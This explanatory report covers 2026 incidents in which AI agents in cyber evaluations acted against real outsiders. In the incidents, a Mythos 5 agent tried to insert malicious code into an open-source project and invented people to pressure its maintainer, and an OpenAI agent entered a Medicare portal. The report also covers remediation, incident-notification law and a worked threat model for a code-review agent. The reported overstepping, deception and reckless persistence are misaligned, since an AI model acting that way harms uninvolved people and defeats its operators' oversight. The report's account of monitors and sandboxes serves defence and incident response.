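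AISI ran seven models 122 times in total to compare two simulated networks. In 10 of these runs, it found 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it concedes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

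Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The actions occurred in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%), one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs, and none of the 44 runs with other models. The difference is large, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused what it had left. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol used a credential that another developer's agent had left in public. Most of the actions also came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

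Unlike Anthropic and Irregular, which had been wrong about the network itself, AISI misjudged how the models would behave on it. The instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they had to leave alone, but did not say how the agents were allowed to use the open internet. AISI says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

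In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. This can't be the whole explanation, because other agents overstepped when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

Checking whether the network was closed would have been pointless in this test because everyone knew it was open. AISI assumed that agents would use the internet only to fetch tools, which no probe before a run can confirm. The institute could have relied less on that assumption by allowing access only to the sites that supplied the tools. It now plans detailed network controls for these tests, as it already has for its other evaluations, and will require staff to justify internet access each time.

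AISI noticed much faster than Anthropic did. The evaluation began on 25 July, and on the morning of 28 July general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had terminated every run and isolated the machines. But the monitoring was not designed to follow the evaluation, and the alert came only after agents had approached real people. AISI is adding monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions as they happen.

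### Anthropic's changes

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models after the incidents, and briefly paused its own. For several weeks it also paused its riskier environments for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. The company told Axios it needed the time to add live monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). By 31 August the evaluations and most of the training had resumed.

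Anthropic moved its high-risk internal cyber tests to stronger isolation and is using its own models to look for weaknesses in it. A new classifier looks for signs that a model is aggressively probing its sandbox or has unexpectedly reached the internet. It blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is a considerable improvement on reading a sample of transcripts later. Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents, though it tested them on cases it already knew about.

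Partners who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards now have to follow a set of practices:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default and can contact only the model's own interface. The partner verifies this before every evaluation.
- Before testing begins, the model itself looks for a way out of the sandbox, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.
- The partner confirms that each challenge is solvable.
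- The instructions state which targets, actions and networks are in scope.
- A monitor that has been given the same scope follows each run, alerts a person and ends the exercise if the model leaves it.

Anthropic also wants partners to phrase boundaries as instructions rather than claims. "You do not have internet access" becomes false if somebody misconfigures the network, and a model that notices the error may conclude that the rule no longer applies. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies however the network is configured.

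Even a well-phrased instruction may lose its effect during a long run. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points near its harmful actions, with a reminder to leave alone any system not named in the task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in the context, but 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. The full run had more than 1,800 actions, so an instruction at the beginning would probably have had little effect by the end. The harness could repeat the scope regularly, but the network rules still have to enforce it if the model ignores it.

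### From an operational failure to a failure of both kinds

Anthropic's explanation changed over six weeks. In its July report, it mainly blamed operations. By 31 August, it described a failure of operational security and two alignment problems, which it now calls biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning means reading evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness means continuing with a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

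The later evidence also weakened Anthropic's most reassuring finding from July, that its newest model, the research model, stopped when it identified its target as real. When the company restarted that model from the same point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts, so the original outcome may have been partly luck.

Giving the model an approved way to give up worked much better. The research model had turned to outside systems after its target machine shut down on schedule after 24 hours. Anthropic restarted it with instructions that allowed it to end a broken task without penalty, and it did so every time within four turns of finding the target gone. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to give up in the original run, after accidentally making its target unreachable, but the command to end the task failed, and so did seven later attempts. OpenAI's agents also had no approved way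 to report an impossible task. Adding one is probably one of the easiest improvements for anyone who runs such tests.

Anthropic found no single cause in its training, but it identified one decision that probably made Mythos 5 worse. It had trained two versions of the model, one with exercises that reward accepting failure when a legitimate obstacle blocks the task, and one without them. Employees found the version without the exercises much more usable, and it scored only slightly worse on alignment tests, so Anthropic chose it. The company is now reasonably confident that removing the exercises was a mistake.

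In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the simulation software is designed to provoke misbehaviour. The models also believed, correctly, that they were in a simulation. Still, a developer that relied on the newer models' better conduct when planning another outside test would be taking a large risk.

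### Criticism from Congress and METR's review

Casar's letter of 2 September followed one in August, which he thought Anthropic had answered inadequately. He objected that nothing in the answer suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That is a fair reading, since the company looked for incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure. He also asked whether the three incidents were the only ones, and a week later Anthropic disclosed the fourth.

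The September assessment met some of Casar's other demands. It included the experiments on what the models believed, and Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its analysis. Casar had also asked whether anybody at Anthropic or Irregular saw unexpected outbound traffic before 23 July, whether anyone collected the network logs, and who had to review them. The assessment did not address these questions, which may be the most useful ones for anyone writing a contract.

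METR may be able to answer this. Its agreement with Anthropic gives it access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. The initial term is eight weeks, which the two sides can extend. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigation.

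METR does not appear to have published findings on these incidents by early November, so the account of why the models acted as they did is still Anthropic's own. METR has published two other pieces on Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) draws only on the company's August risk report. The other, a report of 5 November, examines how Anthropic uses AI in its own research. It is separate from the incident investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

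### What a contract and a pre-run check should establish

OpenAI has said it will review how it and its testing partners agree on scope, isolation, monitoring, stop conditions and incident notices. The incidents suggest fairly specific terms for contracts with those partners.

| Subject | What the contract should establish |
|---|---|
| Isolation | The partner configures the network and tests it. The developer sees the result before it gives the partner access to the model. |
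| Scope | Both companies approve one written list of permitted targets and actions, and use it for the model's instructions and for the monitor. |
| Monitoring | A named person receives alerts for as long as any run continues, including at night. The contract also names who reads the network log and how often. |
| Stopping | Either company can stop a run immediately without the other's approval. |
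| Notice | Each company tells the other on the day it suspects a problem. The partner warns other customers of the same environment, and the contract says who contacts affected outsiders. |
| Records | Both companies keep transcripts and network logs for at least a year. With a six-month limit, the January evidence could have disappeared before August. |

The contract should also make the start of each run conditional on a short check:

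1. Try to reach an outside test server from every machine the agent can use or attack. In the research model's incident the target machines had the internet connection, so a probe from the agent's own container might have found nothing wrong.
2. Look up every fictional company and domain name to make sure that no real organisation uses it.
3. Confirm that the task has a solution within the scope, and that the targets will stay online for longer than the run can last.
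4. Use the command for giving up, and confirm that it ends the run.
5. Attempt one harmless forbidden connection with the monitor switched on, and confirm that the monitor blocks it and that the person on duty receives the alert.

If a test needs internet access, as AISI's did, the script's first step should instead confirm that it can reach the approved sites and nothing else. If any step fails, the run does not start. The partner repeats the check whenever somebody changes the environment and keeps the results with the run's logs, so that investigators can later tell whether the network was closed when the run began.

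## The Australian Medicare portal: when and whom to notify

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August, emailed the agency on 10 September and told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that its own response was "not good enough". Australian law had let OpenAI decide whether and when to notify the government.

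### From the intrusion to the announcement

In November the Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case. The dates below come mainly from Information Age's account of these documents, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. All dates are in Australian time, so the intrusion falls on 19 June.

| Date | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. | 0 |
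| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally. | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia. | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff read the email. | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability, informs the Australian Signals Directorate (the national cyber intelligence agency) and takes the portal offline. | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident. | 92 |
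| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it. | 97 |

### What the agent accessed

OpenAI's public statement, quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, mentioned aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI had already told the agency by email that the agent had also read parts of internal program files and settings, and had created a small test file on the server. The test file matters because it means the agent could write to a government server as well as read from it. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted data or kept a way back in.

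Ministers described the impact as minor, and nothing published since contradicts them. But the early assurances relied heavily on OpenAI's review. On 18 September, a briefing for the responsible minister stated that there was no evidence of access to patient records, while the agency's staff were still checking their logs for anything missing from OpenAI's account.

The number of affected websites also changed. In September, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the agents' contact with three other government sites appeared normal and involved only public information. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state sites, including the Medicare portal, and that some of it was not public.

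### What delayed the notice

The portal stayed online for 88 days after the intrusion, and for about 54 of those days apparently nobody knew about the breach. The agency's systems had not detected the agent, and OpenAI found the incident only when it searched old runs after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at the hearing that the agency might never have discovered the breach without the email.

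The next 29 days were OpenAI's responsibility. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports Kwon's explanation that the company wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. The number of cases may also have slowed it down, since by October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide and was searching about 50 petabytes of data for others. That would explain some delay in investigating each case, but OpenAI didn't need to finish investigating before sending a short warning.

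OpenAI also chose a poor recipient for its email, an address where members of the public report security weaknesses. The agency did not see the email until its daily check almost 36 hours later. Kwon told the hearing that staff had seen the matter as technical and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. But the agency had a 24-hour security operations centre, and OpenAI could have asked the Signals Directorate to help reach it. OpenAI had much more senior contacts too. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email.

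The agency then handled the message as a vulnerability report. Its staff spent the first two working days of the following week confirming the weakness and rated the incident's impact as low. On 19 September, a ministerial adviser asked whether the agency had involved the AI Safety Institute. The agency's head of information security said it had not, because staff had so far been working on verifying and fixing the problem. This was a reasonable first priority, but one employee could have informed the institute while others worked on the portal.

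### Four events that can start a deadline

A rule that requires notice "within 72 hours" is of little use unless it specifies which event starts the 72 hours. At least four events could, and the table applies the 72-hour limit to each in the Medicare case.

| Starting event | Date in this case | Notice due after 72 hours | Weakness of this starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act | 18 June, US time | 21 June | Nobody can report what nobody has noticed. |
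| Detection | By 12 August at OpenAI; 11 September at the agency | 15 August; 14 September | A company that monitors its agents poorly gets more time. |
| Confirmation that an agent was responsible | By 12 August at OpenAI | 15 August | The affected organisation may be unable to confirm this without help. |
| Confirmation of harm | OpenAI and the agency found no evidence of harm to patients | Never | A company can postpone its duty by not looking for harm. |

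OpenAI found the incident in its own agents' records, so it learned what had happened and that an agent was responsible at the same time. Hugging Face detected an intruder about a week before it learned whose agents were involved. If its duty to warn others had depended on confirming the source, it could have stayed silent for that week.

It is best to count an agent operator's time to notify from detection, as long as detection includes reasonable suspicion. The notice should still give the date of the act, so that the recipient knows how far back to search and a regulator can see from a long gap between the two dates that the operator's monitoring is weak.

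A deadline with a vaguer starting point is easier to extend. On 18 September a ministerial staffer passed on news reports that OpenAI would publish incidents "ready for disclosure" within six business days, and those needing a minor investigation within 12. OpenAI decides when an incident is ready, so the deadline doesn't limit how long that decision takes. At the hearing, Kwon said new live monitoring had allowed OpenAI to alert the state of New South Wales to a later incident within 48 hours. That is much faster than 83 days, but how much of an improvement it is depends partly on whether the 48 hours began when the incident happened or when the monitoring detected it.

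### Reporting duties in December 2026

The table compares five sets of rules. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI signed in 2025.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | What triggers the duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | Immediately once a causal link is established or reasonably likely, and at most 15 days after awareness; 10 days for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
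| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Signatories whose models carry systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks | 5 days for a cybersecurity breach, from when the company learns that its model was involved; 2, 10 or 15 days for other harms |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Articles 33 and 34 | The organisation that controls the personal data, to its data protection authority, and to the people affected if the risk to them is high | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people's rights at risk | 72 hours after awareness where feasible; people affected, without undue delay |
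| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | A "critical safety incident", such as loss of control that causes death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Developers of frontier models, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | A critical safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours after learning of the incident or of facts that support a reasonable belief in one |

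The GDPR and SB 53 are already in force, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies only to high-risk systems. The National Law Review reports that the EU's 2026 amendments postponed the duties for these systems to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. In practice, companies have little to report under Article 73 before those dates.

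### Would any of them have covered the Medicare case?

If the agent had entered a similar portal in an EU country, Article 73 would not have required a report, even if the article had fully applied. Collecting statistics isn't one of the listed high-risk uses, and the known consequences don't amount to any of the listed harms.

The Code of Practice comes closest. An agent that enters a government server without permission could count as a cyberattack, and the five days would have ended on 17 August. But OpenAI could have argued that the breach was not serious, and that the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A regulator might have rejected the second argument, because the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions and the agent was working on the live internet.

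The GDPR would not have required notification, because neither OpenAI nor the agency found evidence of access to personal data. If patient records had been stolen, the duty to notify would have fallen mainly on the agency that held them. The agency's 72-hour deadline would have started only once it became aware of the breach, which depended on OpenAI's email. The GDPR's notification rules therefore don't solve the problem of an operator that knows about a breach and hasn't yet told the victim.

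California's SB 53 already applied to OpenAI, which has its headquarters in San Francisco. But the incident seems to fall outside the law, because nobody was killed or injured and the agent's behaviour was directed at an outside website, not at deceiving OpenAI in a way that raised catastrophic risk. It would probably fall outside the RAISE Act for the same reasons.

The definitions of an incident matter more here than the deadlines. Even a 15-day limit counted from 12 August would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI wrote to the agency. Any of these deadlines would have required earlier notice if the rule had covered unauthorised access by an agent regardless of harm.

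On 10 November, Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review and announced that AI companies will have to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents. He also promised a regulator that could impose penalties. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government will introduce the legislation in 2027. The review's third recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), was only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Accepting it did not create a duty to report, and the government has not set a reporting deadline.

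A legal duty to notify only helps if organisations comply with it, and Services Australia has a poor record under the existing rules on personal data. Auditors found that it reported 117 of 165 notifiable breaches (71%) to the privacy regulator 50 or more days after becoming aware of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

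An industry group has proposed a wider definition of a reportable incident. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 100 organisations that includes Nvidia and Cisco, drafted the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a confidential system for reporting and studying incidents with AI agents. Members would have to report three kinds of mishap, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*:

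- An AI system accesses or exploits somebody else's system without authorisation.
- It breaches confidential information.
- It keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised.

They would also report certain near misses. The draft states that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and that believing an environment was simulated doesn't remove the duty. Anthropic's tests would therefore have been reportable whether or not its models took the network to be simulated. The Medicare intrusion clearly falls under the first kind, however much harm it caused.

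Members would notify affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE an initial report within four business days. In the Medicare case, that report would have been due by 18 August. Customers would hear of a credible exposure of their data within 72 hours. A preliminary public report would follow within 30 days where appropriate, and an update on repairs within 90.

Members would have to preserve prompts, traces of the agent's work, tool calls, identities, permissions and credentials. For credentials, a record of which ones the agent used is generally enough, since storing the secrets themselves would create a new target for thieves. Members should also keep network logs, because the harness may miss what a program does after the agent has started it. Justin Boitano of Nvidia overstates the harness's coverage by saying it can see everything the agent does, like an aircraft's flight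 recorder.

SAFE is modeled on the confidential reporting system that NASA runs for American aviation. A pilot writing in CircleID's *SAFE for Whom* says he trusted that system because NASA could not punish him, it protected his identity, and prompt filing gave him limited immunity for an unintentional violation. SAFE promises confidentiality and independent governance but has no formal legal protection for companies that report, so their lawyers may advise them to disclose as little as possible. Australia's planned law might do better, since, according to HeadTopics, companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties.

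SAFE is still a proposal, which the alliance published for comment on 4 August with contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). In early September the alliance's website still listed it as a current request for comments, and no adopted version appears to have followed. According to Cybersecurity Dive, OpenAI and Anthropic were not members of the alliance when the draft came out, so even if SAFE had been adopted, it would not have bound either company unless that company joined.

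### Notifying early or waiting for the facts

The main reason to notify early is to give the recipient time to act. Services Australia took its portal offline the day after it started to test the vulnerability. If OpenAI had written in mid-August, the agency could have done this roughly four weeks earlier. During those weeks, anyone else who found the same weakness could have used it. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said in November that the time between detecting a vulnerability and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. The 10-hour figure probably doesn't apply to every system, but a four-week wait would be hard to justify even if the interval were much longer.

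Early notice also lets the recipient save logs as evidence before they expire. The recipient may have facts that the notifier lacks. OpenAI could see what its agent had done, but only the agency knew what the files contained and whether anyone else had used the same route.

There are also serious reasons to wait. An operator that reports every suspicious transcript will send many false alarms, each of which takes up another security team's time. A first account may name the wrong system or understate the harm, and a company may worry that a court or regulator will later treat its mistakes as deception. Publicizing a vulnerability before it is fixed can also attract attackers. The agency's head of information security wanted OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. That was a reason to delay a public announcement, but not a private warning to the agency.

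A sender who doesn't yet have all the facts can send a dated first notice and correct it later. If OpenAI had written to Services Australia on 13 August, before it knew how much the agent had accessed, the notice might have contained the following.

| Part of the notice | Example |
|---|---|
| Version and time | Version 1, 13 August 2026, 9 a.m. in Canberra |
| Known | On 18 June, US time, one of our agents opened non-public files on your Medicare statistics portal. We found this in our own records by 12 August. |
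| Suspected | The agent may have changed or added files on the server. |
| Not yet known | Whether it reached personal information |
| What you can do now | Restrict access to the portal and preserve its logs from the beginning of June. |
| Contact and next update | A named engineer answers this telephone number at any hour. We will send version 2 within 72 hours, even if we have learned nothing new. |

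If OpenAI established by version 2 that the agent had created a test file, it would say so there and date the correction, and version 1 would stay on record. Everyone could then see what OpenAI had known on each date, and an honest early mistake would be easier to distinguish from concealment. Several of the laws already allow this. The GDPR lets an organisation provide information in phases, Article 73 accepts an incomplete initial report, and SB 53 lets a developer amend its report. Kwon likewise said at the hearing that it was better to inform people "even with partial information".

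A correctable notice doesn't reduce the number of false alarms or remove the legal risk. To reduce false alarms, the operator needs a threshold for notifying, such as a specific outside system and at least one recorded action that its owner probably did not permit. Only legislation or an agreement with the recipient can limit the legal risk.

The sender must also confirm that somebody has read the notice. OpenAI's playbook could require a telephone call if the recipient has not acknowledged an email within two hours, then a call to the national cyber agency if nobody at the affected organisation answers. The incident record should include the times of both the email and the acknowledgement, since in this case they were a day and a half apart.

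## A worked example: an agent that reviews code changes

In this invented example, Fernhill, a company of eight people, runs an online booking service and keeps its source code in a public repository on GitHub. Strangers sometimes propose changes as pull requests. Fernhill wants an agent to read each one, run its tests, look up the documentation for any packages it uses and post a review. The repository also holds a deployment credential, which can be used to replace the live booking service with a new version. UT Austin gives students almost the same system as a ten-minute exercise.

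### The first design

Fernhill's first design runs the whole review as one job on GitHub Actions, a service that runs predefined jobs when something happens in a repository. When a stranger opens a pull request, the job downloads the proposed code and starts the agent. The agent reads the change, runs the tests on the same machine, fetches documentation from anywhere on the web and posts its comment.

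The most valuable assets are the deployment credential and the live service behind it. Fernhill also has to protect the token that can write to the repository, the model's API key, its budget, its logs and its reputation with contributors. The source code is public, so it needs protection from unauthorised changes rather than disclosure. After the incidents of 2026, the list should also include other people's systems, which an agent could attack from Fernhill's machines.

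The design has six boundaries:

- The stranger's text enters the model's context.
- The stranger's code runs in the test sandbox.
- The sandbox and the agent connect to the network.
- The job has access to the deployment credential.
- The agent's writing appears on a public page.
- A person approves an action, partly because of what the agent wrote.

Fernhill needed permission to post comments, so it started the job with the `pull_request_target` trigger. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that this trigger gives a job the repository's own token and access to its secrets, whereas the ordinary `pull_request` trigger gives a job working on a stranger's change a read-only token and no other secrets. The extra access is safe only while the job runs the repository's own code. Fernhill's job runs the stranger's tests, so the stranger's code could take the deployment credential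 even if the agent behaved perfectly.

GitHub has made this mistake harder to make. In June, GitHub (2026) changed its standard download step to refuse the most common unsafe form. It also announced that from 2 December it would block the trigger by default in public repositories that have no policy of their own. But the download step doesn't check code that a job fetches another way, and a repository's owner can opt out of both protections.

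### "The sandbox is secure"

Someone at Fernhill wrote the first row of the threat model in a hurry. The table shows five fields from that row, along with a rewritten version for the same design.

| Field | First attempt | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Sandbox | The stranger's code to the rest of the job |
| Assumption | The sandbox is secure. | The tests cannot read anything outside the project's directory. |
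| How Fernhill checks it | It is a well-known product. | Before the tests, a script in the sandbox tries to read a marker file stored beside the job's secrets. If it succeeds, the tests do not start. |
| What breaks if it is false | Security | The stranger gets the deployment credential and can replace the live service. |
| A mitigation that does not depend on it | The sandbox has several layers. | None |

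Nobody can test whether a sandbox is "secure" without knowing what it has to prevent. The rewritten assumption describes an action that a script can attempt, and it makes the weakness obvious because the entry in the last field has to be "None". Fernhill found the same gap when it drafted the rows for the network, where the job could reach any address, and for the agent's comments, which went straight onto a public page. It used these three gaps to decide what to change.

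### Three changes to the design

**Fernhill removes the credential from the review job.** Reviewing a stranger's change means reading untrusted content, so Fernhill can't avoid that part of the risk. In such cases, UT Austin advises removing something else, such as access to secrets. Fernhill deletes the credential from the repository. Deployment becomes a separate job, which gets a short-lived credential only after a maintainer (a developer who looks after the repository) approves the release. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, recommends both measures in its *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet*. It also recommends that release jobs use no cached files, because a file poisoned during a review could otherwise reach the live service.

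The tests move to their own virtual machine and run under the ordinary trigger. The agent starts them through a tool and receives the log, but never runs the stranger's code on its own machine. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes GitHub's own system for running agents, which keeps the model key in a proxy outside the agent's container, much as Docker does. It warns that the proxy does not block other code in the same container. Without the separate machine, a stranger's test might therefore spend Fernhill's model budget without access to the key.

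**Fernhill restricts network access.** The test machine can now reach only one package registry. The agent's machine can reach only a proxy for the model and a documentation cache, which fetches pages from three sites. Fernhill rents these machines in a cloud account that contains nothing else, so it can control the firewall and read the traffic records.

OWASP generally advises against using a company's own machines for public repositories, and sets conditions for those who do it anyway. Fernhill uses a new machine for every job, stores no sensitive data on it and has a maintainer approve each run for an outside contributor. Contributors whose work Fernhill has accepted before still need approval, because an attacker could earn trust by correcting a typo.

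**Outward and irreversible actions need approval.** The agent now writes a draft, and a short program without a model posts it once a maintainer approves. A sample in OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* similarly separates a read-only review job from the job that posts the comment, but it posts the agent's message unchanged. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a safer design that uses filters to limit the kind and number of writes and to remove unwanted content such as web links. Fernhill copies those filters.

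GitHub also has a second AI agent check the output before it goes out. The second agent may catch things a fixed rule would miss, but by default it uses the same AI engine as the first and reads much of the same hostile text. Fernhill decides to rely on the fixed rules and a person.

People are not very reliable at this either. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the approved actions were probably harmless, so a test that Hyrax describes is more informative. Testers caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier caught 89%. Anthropic was arguing for automatic approval when it published its data, but the decline over a session is a strong reason to ask people less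 often.

Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans they see, which suggests that they pay more attention when there is something substantial to review. A finished review is closer to a plan than to a single command. Fernhill therefore asks for approval only to start a review, post a comment or deploy. The agent can read files, rerun the tests and fetch documentation without asking. Each approval covers one exact version of the code, because OWASP warns that a contributor may change it between the approval and the run.

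### The completed table

These are the six rows for the revised design. The first part covers the boundary, the assumption, the check and the consequences.

| Boundary | Assumption | How Fernhill checks it | What breaks if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted text to agent | Whatever the text contains, the agent can only read files, start the tests, fetch documentation and write a draft. | Every week, Fernhill submits a harmless change whose text asks for another tool. The harness must refuse the call. | A stranger can use Fernhill's permissions by writing instructions. |
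| Test sandbox to other machines | The tests cannot read or change anything outside their own virtual machine. | Before the tests, a script on that machine tries to connect to the agent's machine. If it succeeds, the tests do not start. | The stranger's code can alter the harness or spend the model budget. |
| Both machines to network | The test machine can reach only the package registry. The agent's machine can reach only the documentation cache and the model proxy. | Before each run, a script on each machine tries a forbidden address, directly and through every permitted service. Any success cancels the run. | Fernhill's machines can attack outsiders or send them data. |
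| Review to deployment credential | No job in a review can obtain the credential. | Before each run, a script in every job requests it and must get a refusal. | A stranger can replace the live service. |
| Draft to public page | The posting program publishes at most one comment per review, without links or secrets. | Before each update of the program, Fernhill gives it drafts with a link, a dummy key and a second comment. | Fernhill publishes spam or a secret under its own name. |
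| Maintainer to approved action | The maintainer has read the exact version that the approval covers. | Once a month, a colleague puts an obviously wrong draft in the queue. The maintainer should reject it. | A misleading review or a bad release goes out with a person's approval. |

The second part covers what happens when each assumption fails. The on-call developer takes the first response.

| Boundary | A mitigation that does not depend on it | The signal that it has failed | The first response |
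|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted text to agent | The agent's machine holds no secrets, and its token is read-only. | GitHub's records contain a write that the posting program did not make. | Freeze the run, suspend Fernhill's app at GitHub and save the submitted text. |
| Test sandbox to other machines | Neither machine can merge or deploy. | The model provider's usage record shows calls that match no review. | Freeze both machines and revoke the model key. |
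| Both machines to network | Neither machine holds secrets or customer data, and a timer in the cloud account deletes both after an hour. | The cloud company's traffic record lists another address. | Freeze and disconnect both machines, then warn the owner of that address. |
| Review to deployment credential | Fernhill keeps the last approved version and a daily copy of its data in a separate account. | The cloud company's audit log shows a deployment that nobody approved. | Deny the deployment role all permissions and restore the approved version. |
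| Draft to public page | The agent has no secrets to publish, and a maintainer reads the draft. | A separate mailbox that follows the repository receives a comment that differs from the approved text. | Save a copy, hide the comment and suspend the app. |
| Maintainer to approved action | The filters still apply, and a merge needs a second maintainer's own review. | The planted draft gets through, or approvals come within ten seconds. | Pause posting and have a colleague reread the past week's approvals. |

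The credential has the weakest of the six mitigations. A spare copy lets Fernhill rebuild the service, but by then a malicious version could already have sent customers' bookings to someone else. Fernhill therefore checks this assumption before every run, although it expects the result never to change.

### The remaining risk and who accepts it

The most likely remaining failure is a misleading review. A stranger's text may lead the agent to praise a harmful change, and a busy maintainer may merge it. The normal release process would then deploy the change without anyone stealing a credential. The agent's review therefore never counts towards the approvals required to merge.

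Fernhill also still depends on GitHub and its cloud provider. GitHub acknowledges that the higher-level protections in its own design may not hold if the kernel, the container runtime or the firewall fails. The package registry and the documentation sites may also deliver hostile material, so the agent's machine treats all of it as text.

Fernhill's head of engineering accepts these risks in writing because she is responsible for the live service. The developer who built the agent would be a poor choice because he wants it deployed. Her acceptance lapses after six months, or earlier if Fernhill changes the model or gives the agent a new tool. She can't accept a risk on behalf of outsiders whose systems the agent might attack, so a failed network check cancels the run and maintainers can't override it.

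### A one-page response plan

The severity levels depend on whether anyone saw or changed something they shouldn't have, whether the system still works, whether the incident is continuing and whether the agent has broad permissions. These questions come from the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man.

| Part | Fernhill's plan |
|---|---|
| Triggers | Any signal in the threat model; a failed check before a run; a call to a tool the agent does not have; an unusual documentation request; a complaint from an outsider |
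| Level 1 | Something outside the review has changed or leaked, such as the live service, a public page or another organisation's system. All reviews pause automatically, and the on-call developer gets a page at any hour. |
| Level 2 | A protection has failed, or an agent has tried to get round one, with no known effect outside. The response is the same as for level 1, except that only the affected run pauses. |
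| Level 3 | Something odd has happened that has an innocent explanation. The system opens a ticket for the next working day. |
| Who may stop the agent | Any employee may pause any review. The on-call developer may also revoke credentials, disconnect machines and stop deployments. Nobody needs approval. |
| Order of containment | 1. Freeze the machines and switch off their deletion timer. 2. Suspend the app and revoke every credential the run could use. 3. Disconnect the network. 4. Copy memory and disks. 5. Search for leftovers, including comments, scheduled jobs and stored files. |
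| Records to save | The exact change; the agent's context and raw output; tool calls; test, cache and firewall logs; GitHub's and the cloud company's records; approvals; versions of the model and the rules |
| Notifications | At level 1, the head of engineering within 15 minutes and any affected outsider the same day, by telephone if an email gets no answer. Fernhill's lawyer checks the legal deadlines. |
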